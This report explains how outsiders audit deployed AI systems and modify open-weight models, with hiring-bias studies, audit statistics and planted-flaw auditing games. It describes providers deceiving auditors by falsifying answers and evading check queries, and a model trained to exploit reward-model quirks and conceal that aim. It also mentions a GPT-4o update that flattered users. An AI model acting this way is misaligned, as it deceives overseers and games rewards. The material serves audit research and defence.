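# Auditing deployed AI systems from outside and modifying open models after release

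## What people outside a laboratory can do about an AI model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a passage. This lets it answer questions, write code or sort job applications. A small number of companies build the most capable models. Researchers, journalists, regulators, business customers and hobbyists usually start working with a model after its developer has trained it. They can test the running system in an external audit. If the developer has published the model's internal numbers, they can also download and change those numbers.

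### From training data to a running service

The internal numbers are the model's weights. A model passes text through many layers of small computing units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. Developers do not write the weights by hand but produce them in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes. They first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. Then, in pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no consistent way of answering.

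In post-training, developers shape a model's behaviour through fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller dataset. They may give the model good answers to imitate, or ask people to rate its answers and then use reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward and penalty, to make the highly rated kind more common. They also use this stage to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that few organisations do their own pretraining, so most others start from a model that somebody else has released. They can adapt it without retraining all of it by using a technique called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. An adapter works reliably only with the exact version of the model it was trained on.

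GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. A company that builds such a system usually writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before each user's message (for instance, to screen job candidates). The company may also add filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. The word safeguard covers any trained behaviour or added filter meant to stop the model from helping with harm. The difference between the two matters to outsiders because a trained refusal is part of the model's weights and is copied with them, while a filter is separate software that anyone running their own copy can switch off.

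The developer can then keep the model to itself, offer it through an app, or let customers' programs send it requests through an application programming interface (API). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, though the altered copy stays on the developer's machines. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, though many people still call these models open source.

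| Stage | What the developer can change | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data and pretraining | Which texts the model learns from | Nothing, short of training another model |
| Post-training | Example answers, ratings, trained refusals | Fine-tune a copy, once the weights are public |
| System prompt and filters | Wording, strictness, what to block | Test their combined effect on a hosted service; replace or drop them on a downloaded copy |
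| Operation and updates | Patch, roll back or withdraw a hosted model | Report a fault; on a downloaded copy, choose whether to take the update |

The first two rows of the table cover training-time interventions, which are changes the developer makes before release. Outsiders sometimes test a model at that stage, but only if the developer invites them.

### Four levels of access

An external audit is a test of an AI system by people who do not work for its developer and do not control its training. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) call auditors "external" only if the audited organisation hires them, and call regulators, journalists and non-profits that it does not pay "third-party". The definition used here covers both groups. What either group can find out depends on what it is allowed to see, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish four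 kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, but that is enough to test whether a model treats two names differently. Labour economists have long tested human employers this way by sending out matched applications under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to fourteen language models, with 24,024 paired postings per model for race alone.

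An outside audit can miss a model's bias if the test leaves out small details of the real setting. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés that differed only in signals of race and gender, along with an instruction not to discriminate. With little other context, the gap in interview rates nearly vanished. When they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, three leading commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

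Asking Claude 4 Sonnet for its reasons did not reveal why its decisions changed. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which the model reversed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probability the model gave to each possible output word. An auditor can use these to see how close a decision came to going the other way. Suppose the model answers "yes" to both names, with probability 0.95 for one and 0.60 for the other. A black-box tester sees two identical answers and needs many more pairs to detect the difference. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also lists lower variance among the benefits of seeing these probabilities.

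To ask why the model scores two names differently, the auditor needs white-box access, which means being able to inspect and run the weights and the internal activations (the values that pass between layers while the model works) and to fine-tune the model. Karvonen and Marks had this for four open-weight models. They recorded activations on texts that signalled one race or the other, averaged each group, and took the difference between the averages, suitably scaled, as a direction *u* of length one. They also computed *b*, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model read a résumé, they replaced each activation *v* with

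*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

which moves the activation to the neutral midpoint along *u* and leaves everything else about it alone. They did the same for gender. The gaps typically fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5.

This experiment tests causation because only the internal signal changes, while the résumé and the instructions stay the same. In a further test that supports this interpretation, Karvonen and Marks replaced the names on the résumés with a college affiliation, either Howard or Morehouse (historically Black institutions) or Georgetown or Emory. The models again favoured one group. A college might indicate prestige or region as much as race, but intervening on the direction they had computed from a separate, synthetic dataset shrank this gap too.

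To find out how the model learned the association, or whether the developer knew of it before release, an auditor needs outside-the-box access, which covers documents, data, code, logs and staff. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for an audit, but they concede that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit.

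The four levels of access do not form a simple ranking. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it but may know almost nothing about its training data. The download also doesn't give them access to the inside of a hosted product that a company has built on the same weights with its own system prompt and filters. If that product refuses a request, a tester with black-box access cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter.

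In practice, most outsiders have access near the bottom of the range. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) places external researchers and civil society at black-box access, trusted third-party auditors at grey-box, regulators at grey- or white-box, and only the developer's own teams firmly at white-box. Outsiders also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an evaluation company, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

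### Observing a system and changing a copy

An audit changes a deployed system only if someone who controls the system acts on the findings. New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of automated hiring tools. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has undergone a bias audit within the past year, a summary of the audit is public, and candidates have been notified. Cooley's *NYC Releases FAQ on City's AEDT Law* (2023), a law firm's summary of the official guidance, states that the law does not require any specific action in response to the results. Unless other discrimination law prevents it, an employer could therefore publish an unfavorable summary and keep using the tool.

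Even New York City's legal requirement to audit AI hiring tools has had a weak effect. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit under the law up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, while more than 98% used such tools, according to an industry report. The law covers only tools used in New York City, so the gap between those figures is not a rate of non-compliance. In December 2025 the State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

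People must also agree on what counts as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups, so a given score corresponded to the same actual rate of reoffending in each. The two sides used different definitions of fairness, and a court could not have chosen between them by further testing.

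When the party that controls a model does act, the change can reach very many users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with that of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI can publish a better version, but it cannot recall existing copies or make anyone replace them.

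Post-release modification is any change that someone other than the developer makes to a published model's weights or activations. In practice, the person making the change needs nobody's consent and sees the effect at once, but only in one copy. For example, Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in both commercial and open models, but could correct it only in the open ones because they had no access to the commercial models' activations. An employer who downloads the same open models from their publishers will still get the uncorrected versions. The correction also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

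The same holds for harmful changes. A person who removes a downloaded model's refusals leaves the developer's original as safe as it was, but creates a copy without them that nobody can recall either. Casper and colleagues (2026) count thousands of such copies.

An advantage of auditing a copy of a model's weights is that the findings remain true of that file, though a fine-tuned version will need a new audit. A hosted service changes whenever its operator adjusts the model or the software around it, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a correct conclusion about such a service may mislead within days or weeks.

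### The question and the evidence for it

Auditing and later modification can replace intervention in training for some purposes but not others, depending largely on whose copy of the model is at issue. An employer that wants even-handed screening from its own copy of an open-weight model may not need the developer's help. A job applicant rejected by a closed model can at most hope that an audit will lead someone to change it. A government that wants nobody to get help with a biological weapon gains little from making one copy safe if the original can still give that help.

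Later changes to a model may not easily replace control over its training. Casper and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is difficult to remove afterwards, which is why they give such weight to the choice of training data. But the hiring experiments show that control over training does not guarantee a good result. The commercial models came from companies with full control over training, yet they still showed gaps on race and gender, two of the biases that developers have worked on most. In the open models, a modest change after release succeeded where four differently worded instructions against bias had failed.

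Mathematical theory can settle some questions in advance, for example by proving that no number of queries will distinguish an honest provider from a dishonest one, but a proof applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. In experiments, researchers can plant a fault in a model and count how often auditors find it, but it is harder to know whether accidental faults are equally easy to find. Field tests examine services as users encounter them, including their prompts and filters. Outsiders can seldom confirm the results, so it matters how often the test would wrongly flag an honest service.

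Counts of modified models show how common modification is, but not what people do with the copies. Case reports can show on what terms companies admit auditors and whether anyone acted on the findings, though the parties choose which cases to publish. Laws specify who is responsible for a model after someone has changed it. Whether anyone enforces those laws is a separate question, as it is in New York.

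## Theory: what queries alone can prove

An auditor with black-box access can only query the system and read its answers. What those answers prove depends on whether the provider (the company that runs the service) treats the auditor like any other user. If it does, the main obstacle is chance, and the auditor can calculate in advance how many queries are needed to overcome it. If the provider recognises the auditor and adjusts its answers, a million more queries after the first thousand may prove nothing further.

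### Sampling error

Most of this theory concerns a single measure of fairness, the demographic parity gap. For a model that answers yes or no, the gap is the share of yes answers in one group minus the share in the other:

gap = P(yes | group A) − P(yes | group B)

A lender that approves 50% of men and 40% of women has an approval gap of 10 percentage points. Outsiders can compute this gap without knowing who would have repaid a loan, information they seldom have.

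An auditor estimates the gap from a sample. With *n* queries per group and both approval rates near 50%, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.25/*n* + 0.25/*n*). For 500 queries per group, this is 3.2 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±6 points. If the audit finds a gap of 10 points, the true gap is probably between 4 and 16. A regulator with a limit of 5 points would wrongly fail about 11% of perfectly even-handed lenders, because sampling error alone would push their measured gap above the limit. This percentage is the test's false-alarm rate, and the test's power is the percentage of offending providers that it catches.

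High precision takes many queries because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries. A margin of ±1 point takes about 19,000 queries per group. Matched pairs, like the résumés in the hiring audits that differ only in the name, need fewer queries because whatever the two applications share cancels out. If the model changes its answer in only 5% of pairs, 500 pairs give a margin of about ±2 points.

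None of this arithmetic corrects for unrealistic inputs, such as the bare prompts on which Karvonen and Marks found almost no racial gap. A larger sample of such prompts would only have made that wrong result more precise.

### Rare failures

A model that gives dangerous advice once in a thousand conversations may well pass a test of several hundred. If each try fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 tries without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In a service with ten million conversations a day, that allows up to about 10,000 failures a day. The auditor would need about three million tries without a failure to lower that limit to ten a day.

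Statisticians have had such bounds since the 1930s, as *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes. Drug safety specialists use the rule of three to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial experienced, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Multiplication converts a rate to a daily count, but *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) offers this only as a first approximation, because it assumes independent failures and fixed conditions. A user who keeps rewording a refused request until it works violates both assumptions.

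*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to eight sets of test prompts for harmful behaviour. A model that fails once in 1,000 tries would pass all 313 prompts in one set, StrongREJECT, 73% of the time. Even a clean result on the largest set, which has 2,100 prompts, can only show that the failure rate is below 1 in 701. If the rate that matters is 1 in 100, however, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many. The number of prompts needed therefore depends on how much harm a single failure can do.

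Some published results do not even allow this calculation. A reported failure rate of 0% means little without the number of attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that developers also count different things. One OpenAI result covers repeated runs of a single task, which give little evidence about other tasks, while one from Anthropic covers a set of tasks with thirty attempts at each.

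### Choosing the next query

Random sampling ignores what the auditor has already learned. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called BAFA that uses earlier answers to choose later queries. BAFA measures a different gap, the difference between groups in how well a model ranks examples. Each group's score, called AUC, is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. For a hate-speech detector, this is the probability that it rates a random hateful comment above a random harmless one.

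The auditor starts with a pool of about 50,000 texts and sends a small selection to the audited model. They then train two small language models to reproduce the scores received so far, within a set tolerance, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two. Next, the auditor queries the texts on which the two small models disagree most, since those answers will narrow the range most. The auditor repeats the training and querying until the range is narrow enough.

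On a hate-speech classifier with a planted gap of 0.14, BAFA needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, while random sampling with fixed shares for each group needed 5,956. On GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model that Hartmann and colleagues asked to match short biographies with occupations, BAFA needed 340 queries and random sampling 1,748. On this model, the saving was much smaller when an error of 0.05 was acceptable (148 queries against 212), and BAFA did worse than random sampling over roughly the first hundred queries.

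The method works only if the small models can imitate the audited one well enough. When their designs differ greatly, as with GPT-4.1-mini, Hartmann and colleagues warn that the range is a working estimate without a guarantee. The auditor also needs numeric scores from the provider, the correct answer and group for every text in the pool, and enough computing power to retrain the small models in each round. BAFA assumes that the audited model's answers are genuine.

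### A provider that changes its model after the audit

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider a provider that answers honestly during the audit and then switches to another model. The new model must give the same answers to the audited queries, because the auditor could ask them again, but it can differ on any other query. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof to within a margin ε if every model the provider could switch to has a gap within ε of the auditor's estimate. They assume the auditor knows what family of models the provider uses, such as linear formulas, but not which model in that family.

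An accurate audit can fail this standard badly. In a version of their example, one group has 800 applicants and the model refuses everyone in the other group. The auditor queries 400 of the 800 at random, finds that half are accepted, and correctly estimates a gap in acceptance rates of about 50 points. Without changing any answer the auditor saw, the provider can then accept all of the remaining 400, which raises the true gap to 75 points, or refuse them all, which lowers it to 25.

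Simpler models leave less room for this. If a lender's model is a single cut-off on a credit score, the auditor can repeatedly halve the range and locate the cut-off to within a thousandth of it in ten queries. Any other cut-off that fits the answers would treat almost everyone the same way. Knowing the model's family can therefore save many queries, although Yan and Zhang show that computing the best sequence of queries is intractable in general.

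For very flexible models this advantage disappears. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a model can produce any pattern of answers whatever, no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling. The reasoning is short. How such a model treats one applicant tells the auditor nothing about how it will treat the next. Among the applicants whom the auditor did not query, the provider could accept all of group A and refuse all of group B, or do the reverse. The distance between these two extremes is

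range of possible gaps = 2 − (share of A queried + share of B queried)

on a scale where the gap runs from −1 to +1. The formula contains only the number of applicants queried in each group, so it makes no difference which ones the auditor picks. After querying 10% of both groups, the auditor still faces a range of 1.8 out of a possible 2. To fix the gap to within ±5 points, they would have to query 95% of everyone.

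Few real models can produce every pattern. Godinot and colleagues (2024) therefore extend the argument to models that can match any audited answers and still predict well elsewhere, as many large models can. They derive a lower bound on the range that holds for any audit, and this bound again depends only on how many people from each group the auditor queries. The support here is weaker because the bound does not by itself show that random sampling reaches it.

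Their experiments suggest that the difficulty of auditing a model depends as much on the provider's motives as on the technology. They tried 500 configurations of four common types of model on three datasets about students, criminal defendants and incomes. The most accurate configurations were mostly easy to audit, so a provider that cared only about accuracy would usually end up with a model that was easy to audit. But a provider that wanted to evade audits could choose a configuration that was much harder to audit, in most cases losing less than one percentage point of accuracy.

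*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much a provider can still manipulate its model after an audit of a given size. In one example, there are two groups of 500 applicants, and half of each group is accepted. Even if the auditor queries the 100 most useful applicants, a provider whose model can produce any pattern of decisions can afterwards create a gap of at least 80 percentage points between the groups' acceptance rates. With 400 queries, the gap can still be at least 20 points. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the manipulation was smaller because the models could not produce every pattern.

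### A provider that recognises the auditor

A provider that can tell the auditor's queries from its users' queries can deceive the auditor during the audit by giving it different answers from those users get. This is called audit manipulation. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. This made the library look cleaner to the regulators than Meta's advertising really was.

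Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues proved in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor with a single source of answers cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. In their proof, the provider has seen the queries and knows the fairness measure. It sends its true answers if they pass, and otherwise looks for another set of answers to the same queries that would pass. Unless the audit is worthless, such a set must exist, because without one every provider would fail, including fair ones. The provider sends that set, and the auditor cannot detect the manipulation because a fair provider could have sent exactly the same answers.

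More queries do not help, because the provider can treat them in the same way. The lemma assumes that the provider knows which queries come from the auditor, and that the auditor has no other evidence of what the answers should be. It also puts no limit on how freely the provider can lie. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, add such a limit and show that their adaptive auditor can still estimate the gaps between several groups if the provider falsifies each part of a response with a probability below one half. But a real provider could exceed that limit on the answers that matter most to it.

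A provider may need to falsify very few answers to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 queries, 500 for each group, and the model accepts 250 people from group A and 200 from group B. The gap is 10 points and the permitted limit is 5. If the provider changes 25 of group B's refusals to acceptances, group B's rate rises from 40% to 45% and the model passes. Godinot and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that the provider must change at least (gap − limit) × (size of the smaller group) answers, which here is 0.05 × 500 = 25. An unbalanced sample makes cheating easier. If only 100 of the 1,000 queries had been for group B, at the same acceptance rates, five changes would have been enough.

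### Check queries

An auditor can mix in check queries, to which they already know the honest answer. They may, for instance, have sent the same input through the public service without identifying themselves. If the provider alters one of these answers, the auditor has caught it. Godinot and colleagues (2026) give the probability of this as

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

where *n* is the number of audit queries, *m* the number of altered answers and *k* the number of check queries. The remaining term, *q*, is the probability that the provider cannot tell a check query from the others. If *q* is 0, the provider recognises every check query, answers it honestly and escapes. With 25 of 1,000 answers altered, the formula gives these chances of detection:

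| Check queries | *q* = 1 | *q* = 0.8 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 33% | 22% |
| 50 | 72% | 64% | 47% |
| 100 | 92% | 87% | 72% |

The formula assumes that an altered answer is equally likely to fall on any query. An auditor who can guess how the provider will cheat may do better. In the example, the provider altered answers only among group B's 300 refusals. Twenty check queries drawn from those refusals would expose the cheating about 82% of the time, provided they weren't recognised as checks, while check queries about people accepted from group A never would. But the provider could instead turn some of group A's acceptances into refusals, so the auditor has to check both kinds of answer.

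A more serious difficulty is that the auditor's answers must exactly match an honest provider's. Suppose the auditor pays people to label the inputs, and an honest model disagrees with their labels 1% of the time. If the auditor took any mismatch as proof of cheating, it would accuse an honest provider in 63% of audits with 100 check queries.

### Private knowledge of the right answers

An auditor can allow for honest mistakes by checking a provider's overall error rate. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the auditor holds a dataset with correct answers and flags a provider whose answers are wrong more often than a competent model's should be. The idea is that a provider usually has to give some wrong answers to look fair.

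The dataset has to be private. If the provider knows the data and the permitted error rate, it can choose answers that pass both the fairness test and the accuracy test. Such answers exist unless the auditor regards every fair model as implausible from the start, in which case an audit would be pointless.

Even with secrecy, a provider can deceive the auditor, because the auditor must allow for honest errors and the provider can hide false answers within that allowance. The method cannot detect manipulation at all when the correct answers show no gap, because the provider can then make its model look fair without making it look less accurate. In experiments with American census data and photographs of celebrities, providers could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 points. As the number of queries rose to 5,000, the gap they could conceal fell towards zero for the easy task of recognising a smile but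 stayed above zero in the other three cases.

For this method, the provider only has to answer queries, but the auditor must collect a labelled dataset that the provider cannot identify.

### A second source of answers

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest comparing the provider's official audit interface with a source that the provider cannot adjust for the auditor, such as the website that ordinary users see. If the two sources correspond exactly, a single discrepancy between their answers proves manipulation, but often they don't. For instance, an audit interface may have a field for gender while the public application form has only a name, so the auditor has to guess gender from the name. With French first names, a simple rule based on the last letter was right 94.2% of the time. Its errors create mismatches even when the provider is honest, so the auditor reports manipulation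 only if there are more mismatches than these errors would plausibly produce.

In a simulation with census data on incomes, the auditor used 127 of 750 queries for the comparison. When the provider turned 32% of women's refusals into acceptances, the test detected the manipulation 70% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The auditor needs a figure for the accuracy of the guesses that doesn't come from the provider, because the provider could understate it and the auditor would then attribute the extra mismatches to bad guessing.

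This approach needs a public channel on which the provider cannot identify the auditor. Auditors can change their network addresses and imitate ordinary users, but if the provider still recognises them there, it controls both sources and the lemma applies again. Comparing answers from two sources can also help outsiders test whether a service runs the model it names.

### Hiding the queries from the provider

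In the protocol that Godinot and colleagues published in August 2026, the provider knows that an audit is under way but not which answers the auditor will use. The auditor and the provider first agree on a large set of candidate inputs. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest that commits the provider to those answers. The auditor then draws a random sample and fetches the answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading a database entry without revealing to the database's owner which entry was read. Each retrieval took roughly 0.12 seconds with a database of about one gigabyte.

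Suppose there are 10,000 candidates, half from each group, with the same 10-point gap as before, and the auditor secretly samples 1,000. The provider must now change 250 answers instead of 25 to bring the gap among all the candidates down to 5 points. That is still 2.5% of the answers, so each check query is no more likely than before to hit a false one. The secret sample helps the auditor because the provider cannot predict who will be in it. If the gap among all the candidates were exactly 5 points, about half of all possible samples would show a larger one, and the provider would fail. The provider has to remove the whole gap to be reasonably safe, which takes 500 changes, or 5% of the answers. Twenty unrecognised check queries would then catch it 64% of the time instead of 40%.

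Godinot and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect for seven combinations of dataset and protected group. In each case, the hidden sample would lead the provider to remove roughly the whole gap, whereas removing half would be enough in an ordinary audit. For race in the COMPAS data on reoffending, this raised the detection rate with 50 check queries from 68% to 90%. In a set of social media posts where the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates, the detection rate stayed below 3%. These figures come from formulas with *q* at 0.8, not from attempts to cheat a working audit. The underlying theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for the provider to pass with high probability, but it does not prove that a provider willing to take a greater risk would need as many.

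Of the three replies to audit manipulation, this one requires the most work from the provider, which has to answer thousands of extra queries and run the retrieval software. In practice a regulator would have to require it. The digest shows that the answers did not change once the provider had committed to them, but it cannot show that they came from the model that users get. A provider that knows the candidate set can still prepare suitable answers for all of it.

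### From classifiers to free text

The theorems about manipulation concern classifiers that answer yes or no to each input, and the experiments behind them mostly use tables of personal data or small image models. An audit in which a language model must say yes or no to a résumé is close to this setting, but a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that models which usually handled a fixed prompt safely still failed on some repetitions, and that testing with few repetitions underestimated the risk. About 5.5% of responses failed even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice.

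This undermines the assumption that a provider's answers must be consistent with its earlier ones. If an auditor repeats an old question and gets a new answer, the provider may have changed the model, or the same model may have answered differently. A changed answer to a single check query is equally ambiguous. The auditor would have to ask each question many times and compare how often each answer comes up. With open-ended answers, someone must also decide which ones count as a yes before computing any gap.

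The sampling margins and the rule of three carry over to any output that a grader can reliably mark as pass or fail, as long as the tries are independent. The reasoning behind the single-source lemma also carries over, because it does not depend on how the provider produces its answers. It is less clear how far the result on very flexible models applies, because the theorem assumes that the provider can retrain its model to change some answers and preserve others, which may be difficult with a large language model. But a provider can also override selected outputs without retraining, as Godinot and colleagues (2026) point out. It could store the auditor's questions with their old answers and run a different model for everyone else.

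## Experiments with planted flaws and hidden aims

An auditor who measures a gap between two groups knows what to look for, but auditors often don't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. If they search and find nothing, the model may be sound or they may have missed the fault, and usually nobody can tell which. In a planted-flaw experiment, researchers put a fault into a model on purpose and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. The researchers can then count how often the auditors succeed. If they also include models without a planted fault, they can count false alarms too. Researchers also call this an auditing game, especially when one team hides the fault and another looks for it.

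In the experiments below, the auditor receives the model's answers unedited, whereas a cheating provider might alter them first. Any concealment is therefore in the model itself.

### Stroke models with known errors

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, studied models far simpler than a chatbot. Each model takes 25 facts about a stroke patient, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness, and predicts the risk of a bad outcome six months later. Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model for each of two outcomes (death, and death or dependency) on records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight clean models, for a total of 24 flawed models.

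The flaws changed the predicted log-odds, the scale on which such models add up risk factors. One copy of each model underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients by 1.0 on this scale, which turns a risk of 50% into 27%. Another reversed the effect of an established risk factor so that, for example, a sign of a severe stroke lowered the predicted risk. In the third copy, the prediction jumped by 1.0, up or down, at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

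The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could write code to get the audited model's predictions for invented patients, but it could not see inside that model. It was told to describe the model and list any problems of three kinds, the same three kinds as the planted flaws, but it was not told that anyone had planted one. It audited each model three times, and a typical audit took 16 minutes.

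GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models. The three audits of each model always gave the same result, so it found the flaw in 23 of 24 models (95% confidence interval: 80% to 99%). The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals.

It also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang had written a program in advance to check each report against the model, and had expected at most 10% of reports to fail. Of the 1,089 reports the program could check, 655 (60%) failed. The program checked the model's average behaviour, and a reported jump or subgroup error had to be at least 0.25 in log-odds to pass, which is enough to move a risk from 50% to 56%.

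Liu and Yang then sorted the failed reports again. In 412 of them, the model did what the report described, but the effect was smaller than 0.25. Nearly all of these were small jumps in models built from decision trees or similar step functions, whose predictions can only change in jumps. The median size was 0.15, which moves a risk of 50% to 54%. Another 79 reports were true for at least 5% of patients, though not on average. For the remaining 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, the program could not find the problem in the model at all. On this reading, the auditor invented much less than the figure of 60% suggests. However, Liu and Yang chose the new categories after they knew the results, and the category of small effects has no lower limit, so a jump too small to matter to any patient would count as correct.

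A doctor who received these lists would have had trouble using them. In 68 of the 69 cases where GPT-6 Astra found a planted flaw, it listed that flaw first. But 21 of the 24 audits of clean models also listed at least one problem, and the lists for clean models were longer on average (17 items against 10). The first item on a clean model's list passed the check in only 6 audits, and in 11 the program found no trace of it. Someone auditing a real model doesn't know whether it is clean, so they would have to check even the first item with further queries. They could do this without any patient data, since each report makes a specific claim about the model's output.

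Liu and Yang also wrote a script that used no language model and searched for the same three kinds of flaw. It found all 24, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. This perfect record was nearly guaranteed, because they designed the script knowing what to look for, gave it a list of established risk factors and let it use the same measures as the check. Still, its success suggests that once an auditor can name the kind of fault, a repeatable search that needs little computing power may be enough. A language model might be more useful for faults that nobody has thought to name, but the experiment did not test this, because GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds.

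The audit also gave better evidence about the models than about patients. GPT-6 Astra picked out 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, but only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of variables.

### An objective behind many habits

A fault in a language model may be a general aim that produces many different habits. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model with such an aim for an auditing game at Anthropic. During reinforcement learning, developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score answers in place of human raters. Reward models have quirks, and a model can learn to exploit them to get higher scores without giving better answers. The researchers trained their model to do this wherever it could and not to disclose it. The model visibly picked up odd habits, such as adding needless decimal places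 and unrequested film recommendations.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the model and three found the hidden objective. An auditor limited to queries can see the film recommendations and the decimals, but must guess what connects them. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that direct questioning of this model never worked under realistic conditions.

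In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the model by giving an open-weight model the same objective, and published the result. An automated questioner could get the model to disclose the objective before they trained it to resist such questions. After that training, the model almost never disclosed it, even when the questioner already knew what it was. Two indirect prompting methods that had drawn relevant information from the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts also almost never worked on the reconstruction.

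The researchers also found a recurring pattern in the reconstructed model's activations that appeared when the model recommended a film, added a decimal place or followed one of its other habits. The same pattern appeared when it processed documents describing those habits. An auditor with white-box access who noticed this would have evidence of a common cause, which is hard to get from the model's answers alone. However, the researchers did not repeat the game with human teams and say they are unsure whether the pattern would have helped one.

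Auditors can fail even with generous access. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent the same challenge as the human teams. The agent could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools for reading activations, and it found the hidden goal in 42% of its attempts.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

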